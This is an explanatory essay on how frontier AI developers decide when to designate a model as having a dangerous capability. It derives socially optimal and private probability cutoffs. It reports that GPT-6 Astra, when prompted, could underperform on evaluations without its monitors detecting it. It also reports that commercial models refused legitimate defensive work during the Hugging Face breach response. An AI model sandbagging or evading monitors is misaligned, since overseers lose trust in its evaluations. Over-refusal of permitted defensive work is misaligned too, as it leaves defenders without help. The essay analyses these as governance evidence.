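# Private and socially optimal cutoffs for designating dangerous AI capabilities

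## What does it mean to designate an AI capability as dangerous?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds AI models among the most capable in existence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines frontier systems as general-purpose ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so the frontier moves as models improve. Frontier developers therefore repeatedly encounter abilities that no earlier model had, some of which are dangerous if misused. For example, a model that helps engineers find security flaws in their own software can also help criminals find them.

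Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A designation is a developer's decision to treat a model as having one, and it leads the developer to add safeguards, restrict who may use the model, or hold it back. The developer usually has to decide without knowing for certain whether the model has the capability, so it needs a cutoff, stated or unstated, for how probable the capability must be before it acts. A low cutoff means many harmless models carry costly safeguards, and a high one means some dangerous models are released without them.

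### From test to designation

A dangerous capability evaluation tests what a model can do in an area where its abilities could cause serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the main areas: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and autonomous operation. The evaluation is meant to measure how much a determined person could get out of the model, which may be far more than an ordinary user sees. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks, testers therefore use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings, with the best available software for steering it through long tasks.

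OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a preset score at which the model may have reached a dangerous level. The questions on biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent. If the company wants more evidence, it uses slower methods, such as having experts try to get dangerous help from the model or having outsiders run laboratory studies. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results, judges whether the model has reached the dangerous level, and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations.

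A capability threshold is a written description of a level of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two in each area, High and, above it, Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find and develop, without human help, working zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed.

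When a threshold uses words like "many" and "hardened" without specifying how many systems or what level of defence, two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the description fits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Anthropic's thresholds of the time for this kind of vagueness. The threshold for AI research included a fairly precise number, but the others had none.

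Once OpenAI designates a model as High, it must have safeguards against misuse in place before release, along with tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that amount to the model itself if someone steals them. At Critical, the safeguards are due during development too, and the 2025 rules call for a halt to further development until the company has worked out what those safeguards should be. (OpenAI was rewriting the rules in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

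Anthropic first applied its nearest equivalent, the ASL-3 Standard, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It added automated filters that watch conversations as they happen and block a narrow class of weapons-related help, and conceded that these would sometimes catch legitimate questions. It also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Designation can also cause delays. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company postponed parts of the development and release of Astra, its first Critical model, and planned to open the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

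### Why the evidence leaves a probability

Tests cover only a tiny part of what a threshold describes. Hardened critical systems include browsers, operating systems and industrial controllers, and a tester can try only a handful. Old problems make poor tests because the model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI faced this problem with Astra, which scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark. The company then built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. To avoid relying on those 20 items alone, OpenAI also had experts test the model against a hardened browser and an operating system.

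A model that fails all 20 test problems may still have a dangerous capability. Suppose it can solve one such problem in ten, which might be enough for a patient attacker. If the problems are independent, it will fail all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20).

A low score may also mean that the testers failed to get the best out of the model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a frontier model can do depends on the prompt, the tools and the setting. In an October 2024 entry in the public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, or drawing several answers and keeping the best. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower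 bound, rather than a ceiling".

A newer version of this worry is that a model might do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without detection. This is weaker evidence than finding a model deliberately underperforming unprompted, but it makes a low score somewhat less reassuring.

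Test tasks also differ from real-world ones. Because testers can't let a novice make a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, they use stand-ins such as questions about laboratory procedure, simulated networks, and pieces of a longer job. Part of the evidence that Anthropic cited for its decision on Claude Opus 4 was that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some "proxy" tasks related to weapons. A good result on a proxy makes it more likely that the model has the real ability, but it's hard to say by how much.

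Even if a model has a dangerous capability, harm may not follow. Koessler and colleagues note that this depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. A cutoff applies to the probability that the capability is present, while the chance that the capability, if present, leads to harm belongs in the estimate of how much harm to expect.

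A developer finishes its tests with a rough probability that the model has the dangerous capability, such as one in five. In 2025 the *Singapore Consensus* judged that current tests could not, in general, rule out a given harmful capability, and this has not become easier as models have improved. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

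### The two errors

A developer can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to designate a model as having a dangerous capability. It can fail to designate a model that has the capability (a missed capability, or false negative), or it can designate a model that lacks it (an over-designation, or false positive).

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer designates** | Correct designation: the safeguards meet a real danger | Over-designation: users and developer bear delay, restrictions and expense for nothing |
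| **Developer does not designate** | Missed capability: a dangerous model is in use without the safeguards it needs | Correct release: no extra safeguards, and no need for them |

With the same evidence, a developer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Lowering the cutoff moves both harmless and dangerous models from the bottom row of the table to the top. A developer can reduce both kinds of error at once only by getting better evidence.

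The two errors are also discovered differently. After applying the stricter standard to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it would keep testing the model and might remove or adjust the protections if it turned out to be below the threshold. Over-designation is therefore at least partly reversible, although the lost months can't be recovered. A missed capability may be discovered only when somebody uses it.

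### Ruling in and ruling out

Arguments about designation are often about the burden of proof. A developer might have to show that a capability is present before imposing safeguards (ruling it in), or show that it is absent before going without them (ruling it out). Each requirement amounts to a cutoff for designation.

If "proof" means 95% confidence, a developer that requires proof of presence designates a model only when it is at least 95% likely to have the capability, so its cutoff is 0.95. A developer that requires proof of absence designates a model unless it is at least 95% sure that the capability is missing, so its cutoff is about 0.05. If both run the same tests and agree that a model has a 30% chance of having the capability, the first developer releases it with ordinary safeguards, while the second designates it.

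Real models often fall between those two numbers, partly because many tests work in only one direction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European law, notes that some evaluations can help rule out a capability, but that passing them does not establish that a model has it. For example, someone who fails a written virology test is unlikely to manage the laboratory work, but plenty of people who would pass could not manage it either. A developer that relies on such tests will often be unable to rule the capability in or out, and then the outcome depends on where the burden of proof lies.

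Anthropic and OpenAI have at times taken precautions unless they could show that a model lacked a dangerous capability. Under Anthropic's policy in May 2025, a model needed stricter safeguards if it had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below". Anthropic applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having found that the model needed them. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence that they had. In December 2025, OpenAI went further for cybersecurity and began planning as though each new model could reach its High capability threshold.

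These precedents don't specify how probable a capability must be before it is designated dangerous. "Cannot rule out" might mean a 2% chance to one committee and a 20% chance to another. Requiring proof of absence doesn't settle the probability either. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model lacks a High or Critical capability if its automated scores stay below levels that OpenAI set beforehand. Whether that is cautious depends on how low OpenAI set them. The final determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", in OpenAI's words, and the company's rules for making it don't give a probability. The group still uses a cutoff, because it has to choose some point between certain absence and certain presence.

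### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and cutoffs

The cutoff is easy to confuse with capability thresholds and risk thresholds, which developers and regulators also set. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold concerns how much expected harm, combining likelihood and severity, is too much. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that caps, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. Older industries have similar rules with specific numbers. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

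The cutoff is how sure the developer must be that the model has reached the capability threshold. For example, a regulator might decide that an AI model should add no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a cyberattack costing $10 billion (a risk threshold). Its analysts might work out that a model would exceed this, without extra safeguards, once it could break into hardened networks unaided (a capability threshold). The developer would still need a cutoff to decide what to do with a model that has a 30% chance of being able to do so.

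Koessler and colleagues recommend roughly the first two steps: define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for that role. This is sensible, but it leaves the third step open. A developer can undo a strict capability threshold with a lax cutoff, because if it demands near-certainty before designating a capability as dangerous, the threshold will seldom constrain it. The terminology adds to the confusion. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

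### Who bears the costs

How high the cutoff should be depends on how bad each error is, and people will judge that differently depending on which error affects them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing which AI companies should face outside audits. Some stakeholders will more readily tolerate needless audits, while others will more readily tolerate dangerous companies escaping scrutiny.

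An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who have no part in the decision. Someone giving a late party weighs another hour of music against feeling tired the next morning. The neighbours also lose an hour's sleep, but the host ignores this unless they care about the neighbours or expect a complaint. The music therefore goes on longer than it would if everyone in earshot had a say.

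When a developer misses a dangerous capability, most of the harm can fall on people who neither built nor bought the model. A hospital, for example, may lose its records to attackers using a model that the hospital never bought. The developer will also suffer through lawsuits, lost trust and perhaps new regulation, but its share of the harm may be small. When the developer over-designates, it loses directly through delayed releases, extra staff and computing, and customers who go to a rival. Over-designation also harms others. OpenAI warned that the extra checks on Astra would at times slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

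The developer runs the tests, estimates the probability that a capability is dangerous, and picks the cutoff, while other people bear part of the losses from each error. The cutoff can therefore depend on whether the developer considers their losses as well as its own.

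## How do the costs of the two errors fix a probability cutoff?

The socially optimal cutoff is the one that a decision-maker would choose if they counted every loss in full, whoever bears it. It gives a baseline for asking how a developer's own interests distort its cutoff. Suppose this decision-maker has finished testing and assigns probability p to the capability being present.

L is the total loss that over-designation causes to the developer, its users and everyone else. H is the total harm that designating a missed capability would have averted, minus the cost of correctly designating it.

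If the decision-maker designates, there is a 1 − p chance that the capability is absent, so the expected loss from error is (1 − p) × L. If it doesn't designate, the expected loss is p × H. It should designate when the second is larger:

p × H > (1 − p) × L

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (L + H) > L, so the cutoff is

p* = L / (L + H)

The rule is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Dividing the first inequality by (1 − p) × H gives p / (1 − p) > L / H. The cutoff therefore depends only on the harm-to-loss ratio, H / L, so doubling both amounts doesn't change it.

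Suppose L is $1 billion and H is $200 billion. These are round numbers for illustration, and putting a dollar figure on H is hard when the harm includes deaths. The cutoff is then 1/201, or about 0.5%. A model with a 30% chance of having the capability is far above the cutoff, since the expected cost is $60 billion if it is left undesignated and $0.7 billion if it is designated.

The cutoff is 50% only if the two errors are equally bad. Someone who insists on 95% confidence before designating acts as though an over-designation were 19 times as bad as a missed capability.

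### The same rule in computing and medicine

Computer scientists need this rule for programs that sort cases into two classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate card payments. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the costs in a matrix with a row for each decision and a column for each possible truth. Write c(1,0) for the cost of designating when the capability is absent, c(0,1) for the cost of not designating when it is present, and c(1,1) and c(0,0) for the costs of the two correct decisions. Elkan's cutoff is

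p* = [c(1,0) − c(0,0)] / [c(1,0) − c(0,0) + c(0,1) − c(1,1)]

L is c(1,0) − c(0,0), the extra cost of over-designation compared with correct release. H is c(0,1) − c(1,1), the extra cost of a missed capability compared with correct designation. Substituting L and H gives the cutoff L / (L + H) again.

Elkan requires both differences to be positive, because a cutoff is useful only then. If safeguards did more harm than good even on a dangerous model, H would be negative and nobody should designate any model. If safeguards did more good than harm even on harmless models, L would be negative and every model should have them.

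Pauker and Kassirer (1975) described the rule for doctors a quarter of a century earlier, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their "therapeutic threshold" is the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis remains uncertain after all the appropriate studies. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable because it can kill quickly, with a suspicious lesion in the lung, for which they want near-certainty before giving chemotherapy.

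*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical threshold as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). The benefit is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and the harm is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. If H is the benefit and L is the harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + H/L), which equals L / (L + H).

### What belongs in H

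It's easy to get H wrong by measuring costs from different starting points. Elkan found this mistake in a dataset on German bank loans, whose cost matrix assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The matrix includes a forgone profit as a cost in one cell but doesn't include the profit from a repaid loan as a gain in another.

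The equivalent mistake with AI would be to count delays and restrictions as costs only when the model turns out to be harmless. Suppose they cost $1 billion whether the model is dangerous or harmless, the capability would cause $300 billion of expected harm without safeguards, and safeguards would prevent 67% of that harm, or $201 billion. L is then $1 billion, and H is $201 billion minus the $1 billion cost of correct designation, or the $200 billion in the example.

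Forgetting to subtract that last billion would hardly change the cutoff here (1/202 instead of 1/201). The mistake matters more when the cost of safeguards is closer to the harm they avert. If safeguards cost $1 billion and avert $2 billion of harm, H is $1 billion and the cutoff is 50%, but forgetting the subtraction would give 33%.

H excludes the other $99 billion of harm because it happens with or without designation. Nesse makes the same correction for animals in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, where the benefit of fleeing a predator is only the injury that fleeing prevents. Djulbegovic and colleagues make it for medicine by multiplying the harm of a disease by the fraction that treatment removes. Weak safeguards therefore raise the cutoff. If they prevented only 10% of the $300 billion, H would fall to $29 billion and the cutoff would rise to 1/30, or 3.3%.

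The rule concerns only whether to apply those particular safeguards. Poor safeguards make a dangerous model more worrying, so a developer whose filters barely work should consider something stronger, such as holding the model back. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) also reverses the medical calculation and calculates how likely a treatment must be to work before it is worth giving at a known probability of illness. For a model with a 5% chance of having the capability, safeguards that cost $1 billion are worth applying if they prevent more than about 7% of the $300 billion.

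Harm that criminals would do without the model does not affect the cutoff either. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They count only the harm a model adds, through more attacks, a higher success rate, or more damage from each successful attack.

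Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the stakes. A committee assessing an AI capability would make this mistake if it expected few people to misuse the capability and therefore lowered both H and the probability that the capability is present.

### From a probability to a test score

In practice, a developer has to work out the probability that a model has the capability from test scores. Suppose a single test summarises the evidence. Models without the capability score 0 on average, and models with it score 2. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap. Before the test, the chance that a model has the capability is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.

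The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a given score comes from a model with the capability than from one without it. For these two curves, the ratio at a score of s is exp(2s − 2), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to that power. The ratio is 1 at a score of 1, halfway between the averages, and each further point multiplies it by about 7.4. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The decision-maker should therefore designate when

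(1/19) × exp(2s − 2) > 1/200

so exp(2s − 2) must exceed 19/200, or 0.095. Taking logarithms, 2s − 2 must exceed −2.35, which puts the score cutoff at about −0.18.

Psychologists use the same method to study how people decide whether they have seen or heard something. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives a general formula for the score cutoff. The logarithm of the prior odds against the capability is added to the logarithm of L/H, the sum is divided by the distance between the two averages, and the result is added to their midpoint. Here that is 1 + (2.94 − 5.30)/2, or −0.18 again. The cutoff rises if the capability is rarer and falls if the harm is larger.

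A model with the capability falls below −0.18 about 1.5% of the time, which is the miss rate. A model without it scores above −0.18 about 57% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. The expected loss per model is

0.05 × 0.0147 × $200 billion + 0.95 × 0.570 × $1 billion

or about $0.15 billion from missed capabilities and $0.54 billion from over-designation, $0.69 billion in all. Other cutoffs do worse on the same test:

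| Designate when the probability is above | Score cutoff | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (designate every model) | none | 0% | 100% | $0.95 billion |
| 0.5% (the best cutoff) | −0.18 | 1.5% | 57% | $0.69 billion |
| 5% (95% proof of absence) | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | $1.74 billion |
| 50% (more likely than not) | 2.47 | 68% | 0.7% | $6.8 billion |
| 95% (95% proof of presence) | 3.94 | 97% | under 0.01% | $9.7 billion |
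| Never designate | none | 100% | 0% | $10 billion |

At these stakes, requiring 95% proof that the capability is absent costs two and a half times as much as the best rule, and more than designating every model regardless of its score.

The table also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a rule here. The more-likely-than-not rule makes the wrong decision on only about 4% of models, while the best rule is wrong on 54% but produces a tenth of the loss. Out of 10,000 models, 500 would have the capability, and the best rule would designate 493 of them and miss 7. It would also designate about 5,400 of the 9,500 harmless models, so about 92% of its designations would be false alarms.

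This cutoff is the best available because the costs and benefits of designation are equal there. Among models that score right at the cutoff, 200 lack the capability for every one that has it, so designating all 201 costs $200 billion and averts $200 billion in losses. Just above the cutoff, designation averts slightly more than it costs. Even a model that scores 0, the average for harmless models, is worth designating, because it has a 0.7% chance of having the capability and the probability cutoff is 0.5%.

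In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) explains panic attacks, coughing and fever in this way. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and an unprotected lion attack does harm equivalent to 10,000, an animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 in 100. Nesse concludes that 99% of flights will be false alarms. Strictly, that figure applies only to noises at the cutoff, since louder ones come from lions more often, but most flights may still be needless.

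People don't find such lopsided cutoffs natural. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues note in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (2024) that human subjects in perception experiments move their cutoff too little when one correct answer is more likely to earn a reward than the other. Sorting sights and sounds in a laboratory is very different from reviewing a frontier model, but the result is a reason for a safety committee to calculate its cutoff before relying on what feels balanced.

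A better test reduces both errors. Suppose that models with the capability now score 3 on average instead of 2, and nothing else changes. The best score cutoff rises to 0.72, the miss rate falls from 1.5% to 1.1%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 57% to 24%. The expected loss halves, to about $0.34 billion. If these models score 4 on average, the miss rate is 0.5%, the false-alarm rate is 8%, and the expected loss is $0.12 billion. The probability cutoff stays at 0.5% in all these cases. Most of the saving comes from putting safeguards on fewer harmless models, so developers and users who resent false alarms have good reason to want better tests.

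### When nobody knows the probability

No developer can estimate a probability to the nearest half percentage point. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models had been released by the time the studies finished.

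A precise probability isn't always necessary, though. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) calculate the cost of a wrong estimate in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. If the estimate and the true probability are on the same side of the cutoff, the error costs nothing, because the decision is the same. If they are on opposite sides, the cost is (L + H) times the distance from the true probability to the cutoff.

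Two committees that put the probability that a model has a dangerous capability at 2% and 20% should therefore both designate it, if they accept the stakes in the example, and they don't need to settle their disagreement first. If a committee estimates 1% when the true probability is 0.3%, it designates needlessly, at an expected cost of about $0.4 billion. If it estimates 0.3% when the true probability is 5%, it fails to designate, at an expected cost of about $9 billion. The most an overestimate can cost is L, compared with H for an underestimate.

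When experts disagree, the simple version of the rule uses the average of their estimates, weighted by how much the decision-maker trusts each expert. If two equally credible experts say 0.1% and 3%, the average is 1.55% and the model is designated, although the first expert would have released it. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (Sevim and Felder, 2022) models doctors who dislike uncertainty about the probability itself, as well as risk. They treat at a lower probability of illness when the diagnosis is in doubt, and at a higher one when the doubt is about whether the treatment works. The first result applies fairly directly to AI and favours a lower cutoff. The second is probably weaker for AI, because failed filters mostly waste money, whereas a failed operation can leave a patient much worse off.

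Estimates that are consistently too low need a different fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst cases. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that a decision-maker can either correct the estimates or move the cutoff to match. For example, if models rated at 0.2% have the capability 0.5% of the time, the committee should designate at a rating of 0.2%. Either approach requires a track record, which is hard to get because developers have made few designations and seldom learn whether they were right.

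The objection is partly right. If no available test can bring the probability below 0.5%, the rule requires designating every new frontier model, whatever the test results. The formula is still correct, but the dispute is then about whether H really is 200 times L and whether someone can build a test good enough to clear a harmless model.

### Degrees of capability and degrees of response

Real abilities are more gradual than the present-or-absent distinction used so far. Anterola and colleagues describe increasing levels of cyberattack ability, from helping with multi-step attacks, to finding security flaws without help, to breaking into hardened targets from start to finish. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, two models released in April 2026 completed every step in 2 and 6 of their 10 attempts, which earlier models had never done. Models also got further with more computing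 power, with no sign of levelling off, so calling a capability "present" means little unless the developer states how much computing power the attacker has.

When a dangerous capability comes in degrees, the decision-maker multiplies the net gain from designation at each level by the probability of that level and adds the results. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model has no dangerous ability, a 9.6% chance that it has a partial one, for which H is $5 billion, and a 0.4% chance that it has the full one, for which H is $200 billion. The expected gain is $0.48 billion from the partial level and $0.80 billion from the full one, a total of $1.28 billion. This exceeds the expected loss of $0.90 billion, so the model should be designated. Someone who treated only the full capability as dangerous would have compared its 0.4% probability with the 0.5% cutoff and released the model.

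A single capability threshold can still work if H is the average over everything above it. In this example, that average is $12.8 billion for a model with at least the partial ability. The probability cutoff is then 1/13.8, or about 7%, and the model's 10% chance exceeds it.

Safeguards also vary in strength. Anterola and colleagues treat the way a company releases a model as a multiplier on expected harm. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for vetted customers, and possibly higher if the company publishes the weights. Under their illustrative assumptions, keeping the added harm from a model that can complete the network attack below $1 billion a year would require cutting its exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

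When several safeguards are available, each added safeguard needs its own cutoff, based on the extra losses it causes and the extra harm it averts. Suppose that monitoring and account checks would cost $0.1 billion if the model is harmless and avert a net $100 billion if it is dangerous. Restricting the model to vetted users would cost a further $0.9 billion and avert a further $100 billion. These amounts add up to the L and H of the running example. The cutoff is about 0.1% for monitoring and about 0.9% for restricting access. A model with a 0.3% probability of being dangerous should therefore get monitoring, but the all-or-nothing rule would give it no extra safeguards. At 0.7%, the model should still get only monitoring, but that rule would impose both safeguards.

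## How far does the developer's cutoff move when others bear the harm?

A developer that considers only its own costs uses the same rule as society but puts smaller amounts into it. Write α for the fraction of H that the developer itself expects to bear, and β for its fraction of L. Leaving a model undesignated then costs the developer p × αH on average, and designating it costs (1 − p) × βL. The developer does best to designate when

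p × αH > (1 − p) × βL

which makes its cutoff

βL / (βL + αH)

The developer designates a capability when the odds, p / (1 − p), exceed (β/α) × (L/H). Society's cutoff in odds is L/H, so the developer's is β/α times as high.

Suppose the developer bears 2% of the harm from a missed capability and half the loss from over-designation. These shares and the dollar amounts are illustrative. With H at $200 billion and L at $1 billion, the developer would lose $4 billion from a miss and $0.5 billion from over-designation, so its cutoff is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, compared with 0.5% for society. The developer's cutoff odds are 1 to 8, which is 25 times society's 1 to 200.

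The developer and society disagree only about models whose probability of having the capability lies between those two cutoffs. If that probability is 5%, the developer expects to lose $0.2 billion by leaving the model undesignated and about $0.5 billion by designating it, so it doesn't designate. Society's expected loss is $10 billion if the model is left undesignated and $0.95 billion if it is designated, so designation is better for society.

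The gap between the developer's cutoff and society's depends on the developer's share of the harm relative to its share of the loss. A developer that bore 2% of each would choose society's cutoff exactly, because it would ignore the same proportion of both. A developer that bore 10% of the harm and all of the loss would have more of both at stake than the first developer, but its cutoff, expressed as odds, would be ten times society's.

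A developer that bears a small enough share of the harm has no cutoff. It would do better not to designate even a model that it knows to be dangerous. This can happen because H is net of the cost of correct designation, and the developer pays part of that cost. In the example, safeguards on a dangerous model avert $201 billion of harm and cost $1 billion. If the developer pays half of that cost, it gains from designating only if it would otherwise bear more than $0.5 billion of the harm, or about 0.25% of the total. Below that share, α is negative.

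### What the higher cutoff costs

In the test-score example, the developer's cutoff is higher than society's by log(β/α) divided by the distance between the two groups' average scores. This is 3.22/2, or 1.61, so the cutoff rises from −0.18 to 1.43. The share of dangerous models missed rises from 1.5% to about 28.5%, and the share of harmless models falsely flagged falls from 57% to about 7.6%. The expected social loss per model rises from $0.69 billion to about $2.9 billion.

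Missed capabilities account for the whole increase, costing society an extra $2.7 billion per model, while fewer over-designations save about $0.5 billion. Out of 10,000 models, the developer's rule misses 143 dangerous ones instead of 7, and needlessly designates about 720 harmless ones instead of 5,400. For each extra miss, the developer avoids about 35 over-designations. That trade saves the developer about $17 billion at a cost of $4 billion, but it saves society $35 billion at a cost of $200 billion.

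The developer's own expected cost per model falls from $0.27 billion to $0.09 billion, while everyone else's rises from $0.41 billion to $2.83 billion, an increase of about $13 for every dollar the developer saves.

The same test gives these results for other ratios of the two shares:

| β/α | Probability cutoff | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Expected social loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 84% | $0.81 billion |
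| 1 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 57% | $0.69 billion |
| 5 | 2.4% | 8.5% | 27% | $1.10 billion |
| 25 | 11.1% | 28.5% | 7.6% | $2.92 billion |
| 100 | 33% | 55% | 1.7% | $5.52 billion |

The developer's higher cutoff also reverses the burden of proof. In this example, an untested model has a 5% chance of having the capability, which is above society's cutoff and below the developer's. Without further evidence, society would designate the model and the developer would release it.

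In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the condition for release is that test results multiply the odds that the dangerous capability is present by no more than 1 / (cost ratio × prior odds). Society's limit is the 0.095 calculated earlier, so the results must cut the odds more than tenfold. The developer's cost ratio is 8 instead of 200, which gives a limit of about 2.4. It would therefore release the model even if the test results had doubled the odds.

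### The developer's share of the harm

Courts make a developer pay for some of the harm to outsiders, but it can't pay more than it has, and victims must be able to trace their losses to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A hospital that loses its records to hackers may never learn whether they used an AI model, or which one.

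Harm to customers is more likely to affect the developer, because it lowers what they will pay. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider selling access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the cost. The provider isn't liable in the basic version of the model, but it still gains from making the chatbot safer, because the agencies will pay more for access. It may still invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the gain when they negotiate the fee. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. The incentive would be weaker for the capabilities that developers designate as dangerous, because most victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon would not be customers.

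Evidence from pollution suggests that concern for reputation does little to protect outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared the fall in companies' market value after environmental violations with the fines, damages and other legal penalties they faced. The two were similar in size, so little of the fall could be attributed to lost reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and found the same pattern in newer data. Like the neighbours of a polluting factory, the victims of an AI-assisted attack mostly can't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. But an AI company linked to a mass-casualty attack would get far more attention than an ordinary polluter, and might lose government contracts and staff.

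Staff may also care about strangers for their own sake, and even slight concern lowers the cutoff substantially. Suppose the people who set the cutoff give other people's losses a tenth of the weight they give the company's own. The company's effective share of the harm rises from 2% to 11.8% (0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98), while its effective share of the loss from over-designation rises only from 50% to 55%. The cutoff falls from 11.1% to 2.3%. The effect is large because other people bear nearly all of the harm but only half of that loss.

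### The developer's share of the loss

The developer's share of the loss, β, depends largely on how much of a model's value it can collect from users. If a delay prevents $1 billion of useful work, and users would have paid the developer $0.5 billion above its running costs, β is 0.5 and users lose the other half.

Some of those users defend computer systems. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts how the company's response team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused requests containing real attack commands, apparently because their safeguards treated the material as intended for an attack. The team instead used GLM 5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face bore the harm from the refusals,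 while the companies whose models refused probably lost very little. A developer that considered only its own sales would ignore most of this kind of loss. Nobody has measured how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work.

Competition raises βL, because a developer that delays a model may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The rival gains much of what the developer loses, so society loses less than the developer does, and β can exceed 1. If over-designation cost the developer $2 billion in lost business but cost society only $1 billion, β would be 2 and the developer's cutoff would be 33%.

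### Would a shared catastrophe make developers careful enough?

Matthew Barnett objected in May 2025 that the people who build dangerous AI would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else. He was commenting on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), an essay that argues for holding off on AI that could match the smartest people at almost everything. A factory can dump its waste on people downstream, but a company that caused human extinction would kill its own engineers and investors. Barnett adds that the benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and medical breakthroughs, would be widely shared. Each company's private calculation would therefore include "a big slice of the social calculus". On this view, companies move fast because they think the benefits justify the risks, and people who want them to slow down have different estimates.

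The usual reply is that a company bears only a tiny part of a worldwide loss. If everyone's death counts equally, a company with 5,000 employees bears less than a millionth of the harm from human extinction. Its financial share is larger but still small. If a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, including the entire $1 trillion value of the company that caused it, the company would bear 1% of the loss (α = 1%). If it also bears half the loss from over-designation, its cutoff, expressed as odds, is 50 times society's.

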